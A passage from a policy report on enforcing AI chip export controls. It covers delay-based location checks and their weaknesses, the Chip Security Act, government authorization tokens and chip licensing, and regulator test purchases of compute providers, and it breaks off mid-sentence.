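Each server's reply time defines a circle, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Suppose servers in Madrid and Barcelona, about 500 km apart, each get a reply from the Spanish data centre in 4 milliseconds. Each circle has a radius of 400 km and covers about 500,000 square kilometres. The overlap is about 300 km wide and 620 km long, and covers about 130,000 square kilometres, nearly three-quarters less than a single circle. Its northern tip just reaches into France, so the two replies don't quite prove that the chip is in Spain.

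Verifiers can narrow the area further by measuring how slow the local network usually is. An unsigned proposal, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how landmark servers at known positions could time signals between each other. The verifier can use the timings to estimate how far a signal usually travels in a given time, then set a distance limit that about 95% of the measurements satisfy.

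This gives up the certainty of the physical limit. Some chips whose locations were reported truthfully will appear to be in the wrong place, and the relation between delay and distance varies a lot by region. IAPS found that a signal's round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took about as long as one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. The unsigned proposal recommends flagging a chip only if suspicious readings persist for hours or days.

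### Trials and products

Researchers have measured the accuracy of these methods on ordinary computers connected to the internet. The unsigned proposal cites a European study that was accurate to about 100 km using 80 landmark servers, and a US study that achieved similar precision with 450. IAPS cites research with a median error below 10 km where servers were well placed. This is accurate enough to distinguish Spain from China, but not one data centre in Madrid from another.

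There is much less evidence for AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports a successful "rudimentary" prototype on Nvidia's H100 but doesn't give its accuracy. Nvidia has since built location checks into its Fleet Intelligence service. The software estimates which country a chip is in by timing communication with Nvidia's servers. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, which relies on a Reuters report, describes the accuracy as comparable to other internet-based services. That description is too vague to show how well the software would work near a border or against an owner trying to falsify the chip's location.

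### Fooling the clock

An owner can easily slow a reply down. IAPS cites a 2010 study in which added delays shifted a computer's estimated position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. This works against a system that estimates the most likely position, but not against one that clears a chip only if the reply arrives within a fixed time, because the delayed reply fails the check.

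Speeding up a reply is more useful to a smuggler. Dark fibre, which is spare cable that a company can lease for its own traffic, avoids the queues and detours of the public internet. IAPS estimates that a line between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. With such a line, a verifier that assumes ordinary traffic could place a chip in Kaliningrad closer to a Polish server than it is. Dark fibre still can't carry signals faster than the physical limit of 200 km per millisecond, so it threatens statistical estimates more than checks based on that limit.

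Radio and laser links can exceed that limit, because light travels about 300 km per millisecond through air or space. If a cautious verifier used this speed instead, a 10-millisecond reply would put the chip within 1,500 km. The larger circle makes it harder to clear honest chips. Based on limited experiments with real network timings, IAPS thinks this could happen in more than half of cases.

A smuggler could also take over landmark servers and falsify their clocks. In one study that IAPS cites, controlling a third of the servers moved the estimated position by about 700 km. If someone extracts a chip's secret key, a computer in Madrid can sign on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen, and the response times will match those of a chip in Madrid.

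These attacks take effort, and a smuggler with thousands of chips has to keep the attacks working every day. Delay-based checks seem good enough to catch ordinary smugglers, but a government could probably defeat them for chips it wanted badly.

### Other ways to locate a chip

Satellite positioning is far more precise, to within about 3 to 100 metres, but its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre. They are also easy to fake, and IAPS cites researchers who built equipment to do it for about $200. Europe's Galileo satellites now send authenticated signals, which the unsigned proposal suggests using as an extra check near borders. The data centre would have to install an antenna.

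An inspector in the building can see what a remote check can't, including chips that are switched off. Inspecting a random sample works well if many chips are missing. Suppose 150 of 1,000 chips have gone and an inspector picks 20 serial numbers at random:

chance that all 20 are present = 0.85²⁰ ≈ 4%

The inspector would therefore notice a missing chip about 96% of the time, provided that nobody has put a dummy in its place. According to a 2026 US indictment, three men linked to the server maker Super Micro sent real servers to China and showed inspectors non-working copies with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works, and suggest having a powered-on chip sign a challenge as stronger confirmation.

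Owner certification is the cheapest option, because the owner only has to sign a statement that it still has all its chips. This makes sense for a large US company that runs its own data centres abroad and has a lot to lose from lying, but it is nearly useless against a smuggler.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking owners to send in a few chips, chosen at random, within 24 to 48 hours. An owner could take them to a nearby US embassy, for example, where staff would check them and send them back. Data centres already replace faulty chips, and in one fleet of 1,056 Nvidia chips the replacement rate was about 0.45% a year. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes delay-based checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, as more robust than mail-in inspections.

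| Method | What it establishes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Delay-based check | An online chip is within a certain distance of a server | Slow connections, sites near borders, chips that are offline |
| Satellite positioning | A receiver's position | Indoors, or when someone fakes the signal |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in the building that day | Convincing dummies, advance warning, too few inspectors |
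| Owner certification | The owner takes responsibility for a statement | A dishonest owner |
| Random return request | The owner can produce a particular chip at short notice | Swapped serial numbers, too few places to check chips |

None of these methods works well while chips are in transit, because a chip in a crate can't respond to a challenge. US authorities have hidden physical trackers in some server shipments they considered at high risk of diversion, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025).

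### What location adds to customer checks

A provider could screen all its declared customers properly while running some of its chips in another country for customers it has never declared. According to Epoch AI, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that the Malaysian data centres of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, contain tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported from Nvidia. Megaspeed says it complies with export-control law. Regular location checks could have shown how many of its chips were responding from Malaysia. They might not have found the others if someone had taken them offline, but they would have given investigators serial numbers to ask about.

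Location checks can't catch a Chinese company that rents chips through a front company in Malaysia, because every chip is where it should be and responds on time, whoever is using it. The unsigned proposal explicitly excludes this kind of remote use from its scope, but the remote-access rule targets it.

Location becomes useful for compute KYC when a regulator can compare it with customer records. BIS applies its threshold of 12,000,000 TPP to each data centre, or group of linked data centres, so it needs to know which chips are at which site. Suppose a provider rents 400 B300s to Chinese companies from one building in Madrid:

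400 × 54,000 = 21,600,000 TPP

The provider could claim that 200 of the chips are in a separate data centre 30 km away. Each site would then appear to provide 10,800,000 TPP, just below the threshold. A delay-based check with an accuracy of 100 km would not detect this. A landmark server inside each building might, because a signal takes at least 0.3 milliseconds to travel through 30 km of fibre and back. However, the chip's signing time would have to vary by less than that. An inspector with the rental log and a list of serial numbers could more easily establish where the chips are.

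Delay-based checks are most useful for confirming which country a provider's chips are in. Finding out who uses the chips and at which site requires customer records and inspections.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering a bill to make such checks compulsory for exported AI chips. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025. The original version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification. The House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a revised draft from July of that year, extended this to one year and listed the methods that would qualify:

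- periodic on-site audits or inventories
- periodic certification by a US-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, that it still has secure control of the chips
- delay-based checks using a trusted landmark server
- any other method that the department believes can establish location "with significant confidence"

The list is flexible enough to cover data centres with no internet connection, where an audit can replace a delay-based check. This flexibility also means the Act could pass without requiring any chip to respond to a landmark server. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* praises the bill for letting companies choose their own method. Under later versions of the bill, though, the Commerce Department could require different methods for different regions and companies.

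The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*, a record of the bill's progress. The vote came a week after the Super Micro indictment. In June the bill's sponsor offered a new version as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the department 210 days to study the options, 270 days to propose rules and one year to finish them. The rules would apply when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip abroad, so they might not cover chips already in a foreign data centre. Chips in the United States would be exempt.

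The part of the June text most useful for compute KYC would allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and "current end-user", and to demand the information from anyone involved in designing, selling or guarding the chips. If the department asked for the names of rental customers as well as the data centre's, it could check the two kinds of record against each other. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues that this record should be compulsory. Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring any to be random or at short notice, which would give a dishonest owner time to prepare.

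By November 2026 the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House in January, wanted to keep it in the final bill, but the White House had not endorsed it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that members of Congress were still pressing for stricter chip controls in the bill at the start of December. There was no sign that the Act had become law. If it passes in December 2026, the department will have until December 2027 to impose the first requirements.

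### Cost, security and who runs the servers

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's representatives apparently disagreed in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Representative Bill Foster's claim that they told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster co-sponsors the bill, so he is not a neutral witness, and he says that Nvidia never put this in writing. But Nvidia already sells chips with software that can estimate which country they are in, so "potentially infeasible" now seems too strong for basic checks, though "untested" is still fair for checks on uncooperative owners.

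Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, because chips sit inside servers that may be part of opaque, layered infrastructure. This is a good reason not to treat a chip's location as proof of who is using it, but a weaker objection to checking once a day whether the chip is still in the right country.

The servers should be cheap. IAPS estimates that several dozen would cover the world, at $1,500–3,000 each to set up and $2,000–6,500 a year to run. It expects the whole system to cost less than $1 million for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate much higher costs, $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers plus up to $1 million to develop the firmware. Part of the difference may come from how many servers each system needs. Running 450 servers, as in the US accuracy study, would cost $0.9–2.9 million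 a year at IAPS's prices. If the system covered a million chips, even $12.5 million a year would be $12.50 per chip, or about four hours of rent at $3 an hour.

Investigating alerts will probably cost more. CSET calls the overall cost "feasible but non-trivial" and thinks people have given too little attention to the shortcomings of location checks. It still concludes that the checks would help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive.

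Industry critics also worry about lost sales. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the Act to a 1998 law that put satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded to that law by selling satellites without American parts. The comparison seems exaggerated for a software check that takes milliseconds, but some foreign buyers may dislike any American system that monitors their data centres, however small the burden.

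The security objection is that a new remote function gives attackers another way into the chip. The June text of the Chip Security Act says that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch or anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, but it does not forbid companies to add a kill switch. It also directs the department to study whether later security mechanisms could introduce new weaknesses. *The Chip Security Act*, published by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, therefore overstates the protection when it claims that the Act explicitly forbids backdoors, kill switches and spyware.

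Location checks can be designed to limit what they reveal. A landmark server needs only a signed random number from the chip, with no access to the customer's code or data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version for future chips in which the chip times the signals itself. The chip could then prove that it is in a permitted area without revealing its exact location to the server. This protects the owner's privacy but gives regulators less information for matching chips to particular data centres.

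Nvidia's software uses Nvidia's own servers, so the company would be checking customers it wants to keep. CSET recommends that BIS certify an independent operator instead. CSET also wants a single organisation to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after the chip changes hands. Otherwise a reseller could pass chips on without anyone telling the new owner to report them.

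## Government authorization tokens for very large allocations

A front company can pass a provider's identity check, pay from a business bank account and rent chips that stay in the data center. To catch it, the provider has to find out who controls the company, which the company's documents may not show. A government can compare those documents with tax records and intelligence reports, and can often compel banks to answer questions.

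An authorization token would move this judgement from the provider to a public authority. Above a set scale, a provider could allocate chips only to a customer who holds a signed, time-limited government permission for a stated amount of computing power. The provider would still confirm that the customer is the company named in the token. Heim and colleagues propose a similar system, in which formal rules set when AI developers may use computing power at a particular scale and providers enforce those rules. They add that the US government would need new legal powers before it could have providers halt a training run.

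### The life of a token

Suppose a scheme covers every rental above 10 million chip-hours. Tarn Robotics, an invented Norwegian company, wants 5,000 H100s for 90 days from 1 March:

5,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 10.8 million chip-hours

At $3 per chip-hour, this costs $32.4 million. It comes to about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations at 40% utilisation.

**Application.** In January Tarn sends the authority its ownership papers, the purpose of the computing, the dates and a provisional contract with a provider. Requiring a contract discourages companies from collecting permissions they don't need. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the AI Diffusion Rule, similarly required exporters to attach a real purchase order to a licence application, though the order could depend on approval.

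The authority vets Tarn by tracing its ownership to the ultimate parent company, examining where the money comes from, and assessing whether the stated purpose needs 5,000 chips.

**Issue.** The token is a short file with the authority's signature. It contains:

- a token number
- Tarn's company number and the public half of its hardware login key
- the approved purpose
- the amount of computing power, and the most chips Tarn may use at once
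- the first and last day of use

Without the limit on chips used at once, Tarn could use its 10.8 million chip-hours to run 45,000 chips for ten days. A B300 has about 3.4 times the TPP of an H100, so Tarn could also more than triple its computing power by switching from H100s to B300s. The authority can prevent this by naming the chip or by counting the allowance in TPP-hours.

The provider's software verifies the token's signature with the authority's public key. It then sends a random number, which Tarn signs with its login key, so a thief who has copied only the token file can't use it. Before starting the rental, the provider deducts the chip-hours from the token's balance.

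**Expiry and revocation.** After 29 May, providers reject the token even if Tarn has hours left. The authority can revoke it earlier by marking it invalid in a shared record that providers check every hour. Giving Tarn a day to save its work would use 120,000 chip-hours. A sale of the company should suspend the token until the authority has vetted the new owner.

### Spending one token at two providers

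The signature shows that the authority issued the token and that nobody has altered it, but not how much Tarn has already used. If Tarn presents the token to two providers that check only the signature, each may rent it 5,000 chips for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours in total. With ten providers, Tarn could get 108 million chip-hours, enough for about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Digital money has the same problem, known as double spending.

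Providers can prevent it with a shared online ledger in which they reserve chip-hours before a rental starts:

| Date | Event | Chip-hours still available |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | The authority issues the token | 10.8 million |
| 22 February | The first provider reserves 3,000 chips for 90 days | 4.32 million |
| 23 February | The second provider tries to reserve 5,000 chips for 90 days and fails | 4.32 million |
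| 23 February | The second provider reserves 2,000 chips for 90 days | 0 |
| 29 April | Tarn ends the first rental after 60 days, and the provider returns the rest | 2.16 million |

The ledger has to process requests one at a time, because otherwise two providers that ask in the same second could both see the full balance. If the ledger goes offline, rentals that already have a reservation can continue, so an outage delays only new rentals.

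The authority could avoid the need for a shared ledger by issuing two tokens, each valid at one named provider. But Tarn would then have to know in advance how it would split its allocation between the providers, and apply again whenever the split changed.

The AI Diffusion Rule's yearly limit of 26,900,000 TPP for buyers without a licence covered all sellers combined, but sellers had no shared count of purchases. Each seller relied on the buyer's own certificate that it was within the limit, and had 30 days after the shipment to send that certificate to BIS. A dishonest buyer could have given the same statement to ten sellers and ordered nearly 5,000 B300s in total. BIS planned to track the rule's separate limits on whole countries itself by adding up the licences it had granted.

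### Licence numbers, signed tokens and licensed chips

The simplest permission is a licence number that the provider looks up on a government website. Exporters already work this way. *New BIS License Types* (2025) announced the codes C76 and C77 in the US export filing system for two kinds of approved data-centre company. Anyone can copy a number, so someone has to check that it belongs to the customer and track how much computing power the customer rents under it. With a few dozen customers, officials could do this by hand.

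A signed token automates those checks. Nobody appears to have built one for compute rental or published a complete design, but the components are widely used. Many websites, for example, use signed, expiring tokens to keep users logged in. The main weakness is that a complicit provider can skip the check.

In the third version, the chip itself enforces the permission. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, gives a detailed design for this "offline licensing", an idea he credits to Aarne, Fist and Withers and to Kulp and colleagues:

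1. When the chip starts, it searches its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and that the regulator's signature is valid.
3. It permanently records the number and adds the licensed amount to its allowance, which it measures in clock cycles (the ticks that pace its work).
4. It subtracts cycles as it runs. At zero, it stops until it finds another licence.

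Because each licence works once on one chip, the regulator does not need an online ledger to prevent double spending. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. For a chip that runs at 1.75 billion cycles a second:

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.75 × 10⁹) ≈ 571,000 seconds ≈ 6.6 days

Tarn's rental would need 14 such licences per chip, or 70,000 in all. A regulator can't recall a licence from a disconnected chip, only decline to issue the next one, so shorter licences let it stop a customer sooner. But the chip has to record used licences in memory that its owner can't rewrite, and Petrie thinks there may be only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used one bit, 100 bits would last less than two years. Longer licences would save memory but delay revocation.

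Petrie also considers attacks in which an owner might load old firmware, tamper with the meter or stockpile licences for later. Someone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue unlimited licences, so he suggests requiring signatures from several regulators. He concedes that a firmware version would still be vulnerable to physical attacks, though these might be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

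A more basic problem for customer checks is that the licence names the chip, not the person renting it. A complicit provider could get licences for Tarn's 5,000 chips and let another company use them. Chip licences are therefore better at disabling stolen or smuggled chips than at exposing front companies.

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware prototype would take about three months and a sturdier version six. He believed the H100 already had the most important security features. There is no public sign that a chip maker has built either version. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes research on such licensing as "nascent" and names Intel On Demand as a related commercial product, through which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a processor they already own.

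Nvidia's attempt in 2021 to limit cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards is less encouraging. Nvidia accidentally removed the limit on one card with a driver release, and developers of mining software later bypassed it on others. Petrie expects licensing to be simpler to build, because the chip doesn't have to detect what kind of work it is doing. But a customer who wants to train a frontier model can spend far more on an attack than a hobbyist miner can.

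A stronger version would put the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that enforces the rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers both retrofitting existing chips and building the protection into new ones.

| Version | Described by | What prevents reuse | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence number | *New BIS License Types*, for exports | Officials keep the count | Standard for exports; unused for rental |
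| Signed token | Heim and colleagues, who propose access rules but no token format | Shared online ledger | Not built for rental |
| Chip licence | Petrie; Petrie and Aarne | Each licence works once, on one chip | Designs only |

### Two permissions that no longer exist

From October 2024, a data centre abroad could apply to become a "validated end user", a status that let US suppliers ship it chips without a separate licence for each order. Applicants had to list the items they wanted and the addresses of their sites, according to King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program* (2024). Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS could also ask for detailed information about the data centre's customers. A committee from several government departments vetted applicants. BIS could require assurances from the host government and agreement to on-site reviews, and it named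 the approved sites in its regulations.

This programme vetted data centres and relied on them to screen their customers, whereas a token authority would vet the customers itself. The programme shows that the US government can design a demanding approval process, but it is weak evidence that officials would recognise a front company. There seem to be no public figures on how many data centres BIS approved or how long approvals took.

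In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule added allocations. An approved company outside the closest US allies could install up to 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in any one country in the first quarter of 2025, rising to 5,064 million (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. BIS chose these amounts to keep such companies roughly a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. In most countries, companies without this approval shared a national allocation of 790 million TPP, which the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) equated to 50,000 advanced chips.

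A token authority could copy parts of BIS's approach. A published schedule for raising the threshold would keep it from going out of date as training runs grow. BIS also required both companies to hold an authorization when one owned the chips and another operated them, which made it harder for an unapproved company to gain access through an approved partner. But companies could get around a per-company allowance by splitting their use among affiliates, so the authority should set one limit for all companies under the same ultimate parent.

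Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, calls the country limits "an admission of the practical limits of enforcement". BIS could not watch every chip, so it tried to reduce the surplus that might leak to China. The fixed amount on a token similarly limits how much computing power an evader gets if the vetting fails.

The allocations were never tested in practice because BIS announced in May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The remote-access rule formally ended both the allocations and the validated end-user programme for data centres, though Holland & Knight says it keeps an exception for certain preapproved companies in the United Arab Emirates.

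#### How long an approval takes

US export licences took about 38 days on average in the 2023 fiscal year. A 1995 presidential order requires agencies to settle an application, or refer it to the President, within 90 days. Exporters of some less powerful chips could use a lighter procedure, notifying BIS and waiting 25 days for a licence number, according to Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024).

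If Tarn had to pay for its 5,000 chips while it waited, the delay would be expensive:

| Wait | Idle chip-hours | Cost at $3 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 25 days | 3.0 million | $9.0 million |
| 38 days | 4.6 million | $13.7 million |
| 90 days | 10.8 million | $32.4 million |

A 90-day wait would cost as much as the computing itself. The authority can avoid most of this cost by vetting regular customers once a year and then issuing each token within a few days. A new company would still face the full wait, which would give established developers an advantage.

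### How many customers would need a token

No public source seems to report how many customers exceed any given threshold. In January 2025, BIS still described models trained with 10²⁶ operations as the next generation, and it knew of no open-weight model (one that anyone can download) trained with more.

Training runs of that size have probably become more common since. A developer that used 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would have reached 1.6 × 10²⁶ by 2026 if its runs doubled in size every year, the slower of the two rates that Heim and Egan expected. How many developers have done so is unclear, but a few dozen worldwide seems a reasonable guess for late 2026. Some of them own their chips, so they would not need a token. Egan and Heim leave open the possibility of a wider scheme that would also cover companies' in-house computing.

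A rough upper limit comes from the supply of chips. If providers rented out the equivalent of 10 million H100s (an assumption), they would sell 87.6 billion chip-hours a year:

at 69 million chip-hours (10²⁶ operations) each: at most 1,270 customers

at 10 million chip-hours each: at most 8,760 customers

The true numbers must be far lower, because the largest customers use many times the threshold. If 40 customers each apply four times a year and each application takes ten working days, the authority would need seven or eight analysts. At the lower threshold, which Tarn only just exceeds, it might need hundreds. Tokens therefore make sense only for the very largest customers, and catching an evader who splits an order into smaller ones requires linking accounts.

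### One authority instead of many providers

The best argument for tokens is that an evader can't get around a refusal by trying another provider. The evader in the earlier example had an 89% chance of getting past at least one of ten providers. Against a single authority no better at catching evaders than each of those providers, the chance would be only 20%, provided that a refused applicant couldn't reapply under another name. The authority would also see every application, so it could notice if five companies named the same director.

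If Tarn turned out to be a front company, investigators could use the ledger to look up every provider that had served it and the official who had approved it.

A mistaken government approval would be valid at every provider, and providers might relax their own checks once a customer had one. They should therefore still have to report signs of evasion, such as all of an approved Norwegian company's staff logging in from Shenzhen.

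A single authority is also an obvious target for bribery. Requiring several signatures protects against a stolen key but helps less if every signatory relies on the same corrupt report. Officials could come under pressure to delay a company that had annoyed the government, or to favour its competitor. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that regulators with too much power over chips could hinder legitimate business and infringe personal freedoms.

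A government can withdraw an authorization even if its holder has done nothing wrong. In 2025 the US government withdrew validated end-user status from chip factories in China owned by Samsung and SK Hynix, with about four months' notice (BIS, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*). That would be long enough to finish Tarn's 90-day run, but a developer planning several years of training could not count on keeping its authorization throughout.

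Written criteria and a right of appeal would limit abuse, but a deadline for decisions is harder to design. Automatic approval after a missed deadline would let an evader submit an application too complicated to review in time, while automatic refusal would let officials block a company by doing nothing. As a compromise, the government could release a tenth of the requested amount if it missed the deadline and pass the case to an independent reviewer.

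Applicants would also have to reveal their plans. Tarn tells officials months in advance that it intends to train a model, how large the run will be and which provider it has chosen. A leak could help competitors or move share prices. The authority can at least keep the purpose in its own files and give providers a reference number instead, since they need only the customer's identity, the limits and the remaining balance.

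Foreign providers may ignore the scheme. WilmerHale already questions how far BIS can regulate computing services that non-US companies sell abroad. The United States could deny new chips to providers that don't check tokens, but, as with the remote-access rule, this would only influence providers that plan to buy more. Chip licences could constrain the others only if their chips had the necessary firmware. Petrie suggests making the firmware update a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in future purchases.

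Allied governments could agree to accept each other's tokens, so that a token issued in Norway would be valid in Spain. This would cover more providers and spare customers from applying twice. But an evader refused by one government could apply to the others, and a token from a single lenient government would be valid in every participating country.

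## Test purchases and audits by regulators

A token keeps an evader out only if the provider checks it, and most of the other measures also depend on providers doing their job. An outsider can't easily tell a provider that skips its checks from one that does them well, because both have a written policy and folders of passports and register extracts. Neither provider knows how many evaders it has accepted, because an evader who gets through looks like any other customer. The number of refusals is a poor guide, since a provider that refuses nobody may have careless staff or only honest customers.

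The remote-access rule does not close this gap, because a chip seller usually learns about a data centre's customer checks from the data centre itself. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that enforcement without verification "invites covert circumvention", and compare verification to a tax audit.

### Four kinds of check

In a file audit, the regulator selects a sample of customers, asks the provider for their documents, and compares these with company registers. The regulator should draw the sample from billing records instead of the provider's identity files, because customers whom nobody checked appear only in the billing records.

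A system audit examines how the provider reaches its decisions. The regulator could enter ten invented accounts with the same payment card into a copy of the provider's matching software to see whether the software links them. The regulator could also review 50 old alerts to find out who closed them and why.

In a test purchase, an investigator poses as a risky customer and tries to rent chips. This shows what staff do when they don't know anyone is watching.

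Finally, the regulator can compare the provider's declared capacity with outside data, such as customs records of chip imports and electricity use.

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| File audit | Missing or outdated papers | Good forgeries; customers the provider never billed |
| System audit | Software that fails to link accounts; alerts nobody reads | Staff who ignore the system |
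| Test purchase | Weak checks on new customers | Later changes of control; favours for existing customers |
| Capacity comparison | Chips or customers missing from the records | Who is behind a declared customer |

A complicit provider could pass every test purchase by refusing suspicious strangers while still serving an evader it already knew. The regulator therefore also needs audits and outside data.

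### Designing a test purchase for compute

Submitting a forged passport is normally a crime, so investigators need a law that permits them to use one in a test. US export law already allows undercover investigations, but routine tests of providers not suspected of wrongdoing may need separate authority.

For test purchases to reveal violations, the law would also have to make it an offence to skip a required check, whoever the customer turns out to be. Renting chips to a tester posing as a Chinese company probably violates no export restriction, because the tester is not a Chinese company.

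The invented customers should range from easy to very hard to catch:

| Customer | Application | What a good provider does |
|---|---|---|
| False identity | A poor forgery and a request for eight chips | Rejects the document |
| Declared Chinese subsidiary | Honest papers and a request for 300 B300s | Notices that 16.2 million TPP is above the remote-access threshold |
| Company with a foreign parent | The parent appears only in another country's register | Finds the parent and asks about it |
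| Front company | Clean papers and a nominee owner | Asks who controls the company and where its money comes from |
| Honest but unusual customer | A new university spin-off with little trading history | Accepts it without a long delay |

Some test purchases should come from legitimate buyers, because otherwise a provider could get a perfect score by refusing everyone. Many careful providers would fail to catch a test buyer using a front company, so the regulator should use that test to learn how much checks can achieve before it punishes anyone for failing.

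Random selection keeps providers from predicting when they will be tested and officials from testing only companies they dislike. If every provider had the same chance of selection, though, most tests would probably go to small companies. The regulator might therefore reserve half its tests for operators with enough chips to exceed the remote-access threshold.

The investigator can close a small online account as soon as the provider grants access, before loading any software. A large order has to stop earlier, when the provider sends a contract ready to sign, because holding 300 chips for a day would cost the provider $21,600 in lost rent at $3 per chip-hour. Some providers may make their final checks after the contract stage, so the regulator should ask to see the provider's file on the customer before recording a failure.

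Each test has one of four results: the provider refuses for a good reason, asks the right questions, accepts the customer without asking them, or never replies. The last result needs its own category because a sales team may ignore an email out of suspicion or because it is busy.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose providers wrongly accept one risky customer in ten. The chance that 29 independent tests all go well is:

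0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%

The regulator therefore has a 95.3% chance of seeing at least one failure. With 28 tests, the chance would fall just short of 95%. The number of tests needed rises quickly as providers get better:

| Risky customers wrongly accepted | Tests needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Finding a failure is much easier than measuring how often checks fail. If three of 29 tests fail, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. Estimating a rate of 10% to within three percentage points takes about 380 tests. If no checks fail in 29 tests, the regulator can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 10%, but an evader willing to apply many times may still get through.

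These figures describe the market as a whole, because 29 false applications for thousands of chips would stand out if they all went to one provider. If 30 providers each take one test and three fail, all 30 may make occasional mistakes, or those three may accept anyone. The regulator can tell which by testing those three twice more. A provider that accepts anyone will fail both new tests, while one that makes a mistake one time in ten has only a 1% chance of failing both.

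### Undercover tests in other fields

No regulator or researcher appears to have published results from test purchases designed to assess compute providers' customer checks. The AI Security Institute tested whether AI models could pass an identity check, but the check was simulated. The evidence on how often real checks fail therefore comes from other kinds of business.

The largest experiment tested agents who set up companies for clients and could supply an evader with a front company. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2012) sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 of these agents in 182 countries. They posed as consultants who wanted a company without revealing its owner. Some of the invented customers looked harmless, while others had signs of corruption or links to terrorism. International standards call for agents to identify the real owner, but in 48% of the replies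 the agent did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% the agent asked for no identity documents at all.

Agents in tax havens followed the standards more often than agents in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Telling agents about the standards did not make them more careful. Offering to pay extra made them much less likely to ask for identification, which is worrying for compute rental because Moonshot AI's reported negotiations included a premium of 30% to 50%. However, the study measured replies to emails, so some agents might have asked for documents later.

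The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has run undercover tests more closely related to export control. In 2009 it reported that its investigators had used a front company and false identities to buy sensitive military and dual-use technology from US sellers. They then sent dummy versions of some items abroad without anyone stopping them.

GAO also created three fictional companies that applied for licences to hold radioactive material, and reported the results in 2016. Officials visited the companies' premises, which helped them reject two, but they licensed the third because they accepted its promises about what it would do later. That company then got commitments from sellers for a combined quantity more dangerous than any single order, and nobody added up the orders. Three applications are far too few to estimate a failure rate.

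In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported testing 38 companies that make DNA to order. With the FBI's approval, they placed orders that good screening should have stopped, and 36 of the companies filled them. The test mainly measured whether companies recognised a dangerous order, so it is weaker evidence about identity checks, but it shows that an industry can have screening in place and still fail almost every test.

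Tobacco sales provide better evidence on the effects of long-term testing. US states have to send teenagers into randomly chosen shops to try to buy tobacco, and can lose federal money if too many shops sell it to them. Without these tests, nobody would have known the share of shops that did so, which fell from about 40% in 1997 to about 10% in the early 2010s. Other anti-smoking measures probably contributed to the fall.

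### What BIS can inspect now

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already sends officers to check whether exported goods are where they should be and whether buyers use them as declared. It completed 1,840 of these end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The checks covered every kind of controlled product, not only chips, and all but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. BIS handled about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, so it made roughly one check before shipment for every 560 applications.

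Export control officers posted abroad did about 88% of the checks. There were 12 of them in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025):

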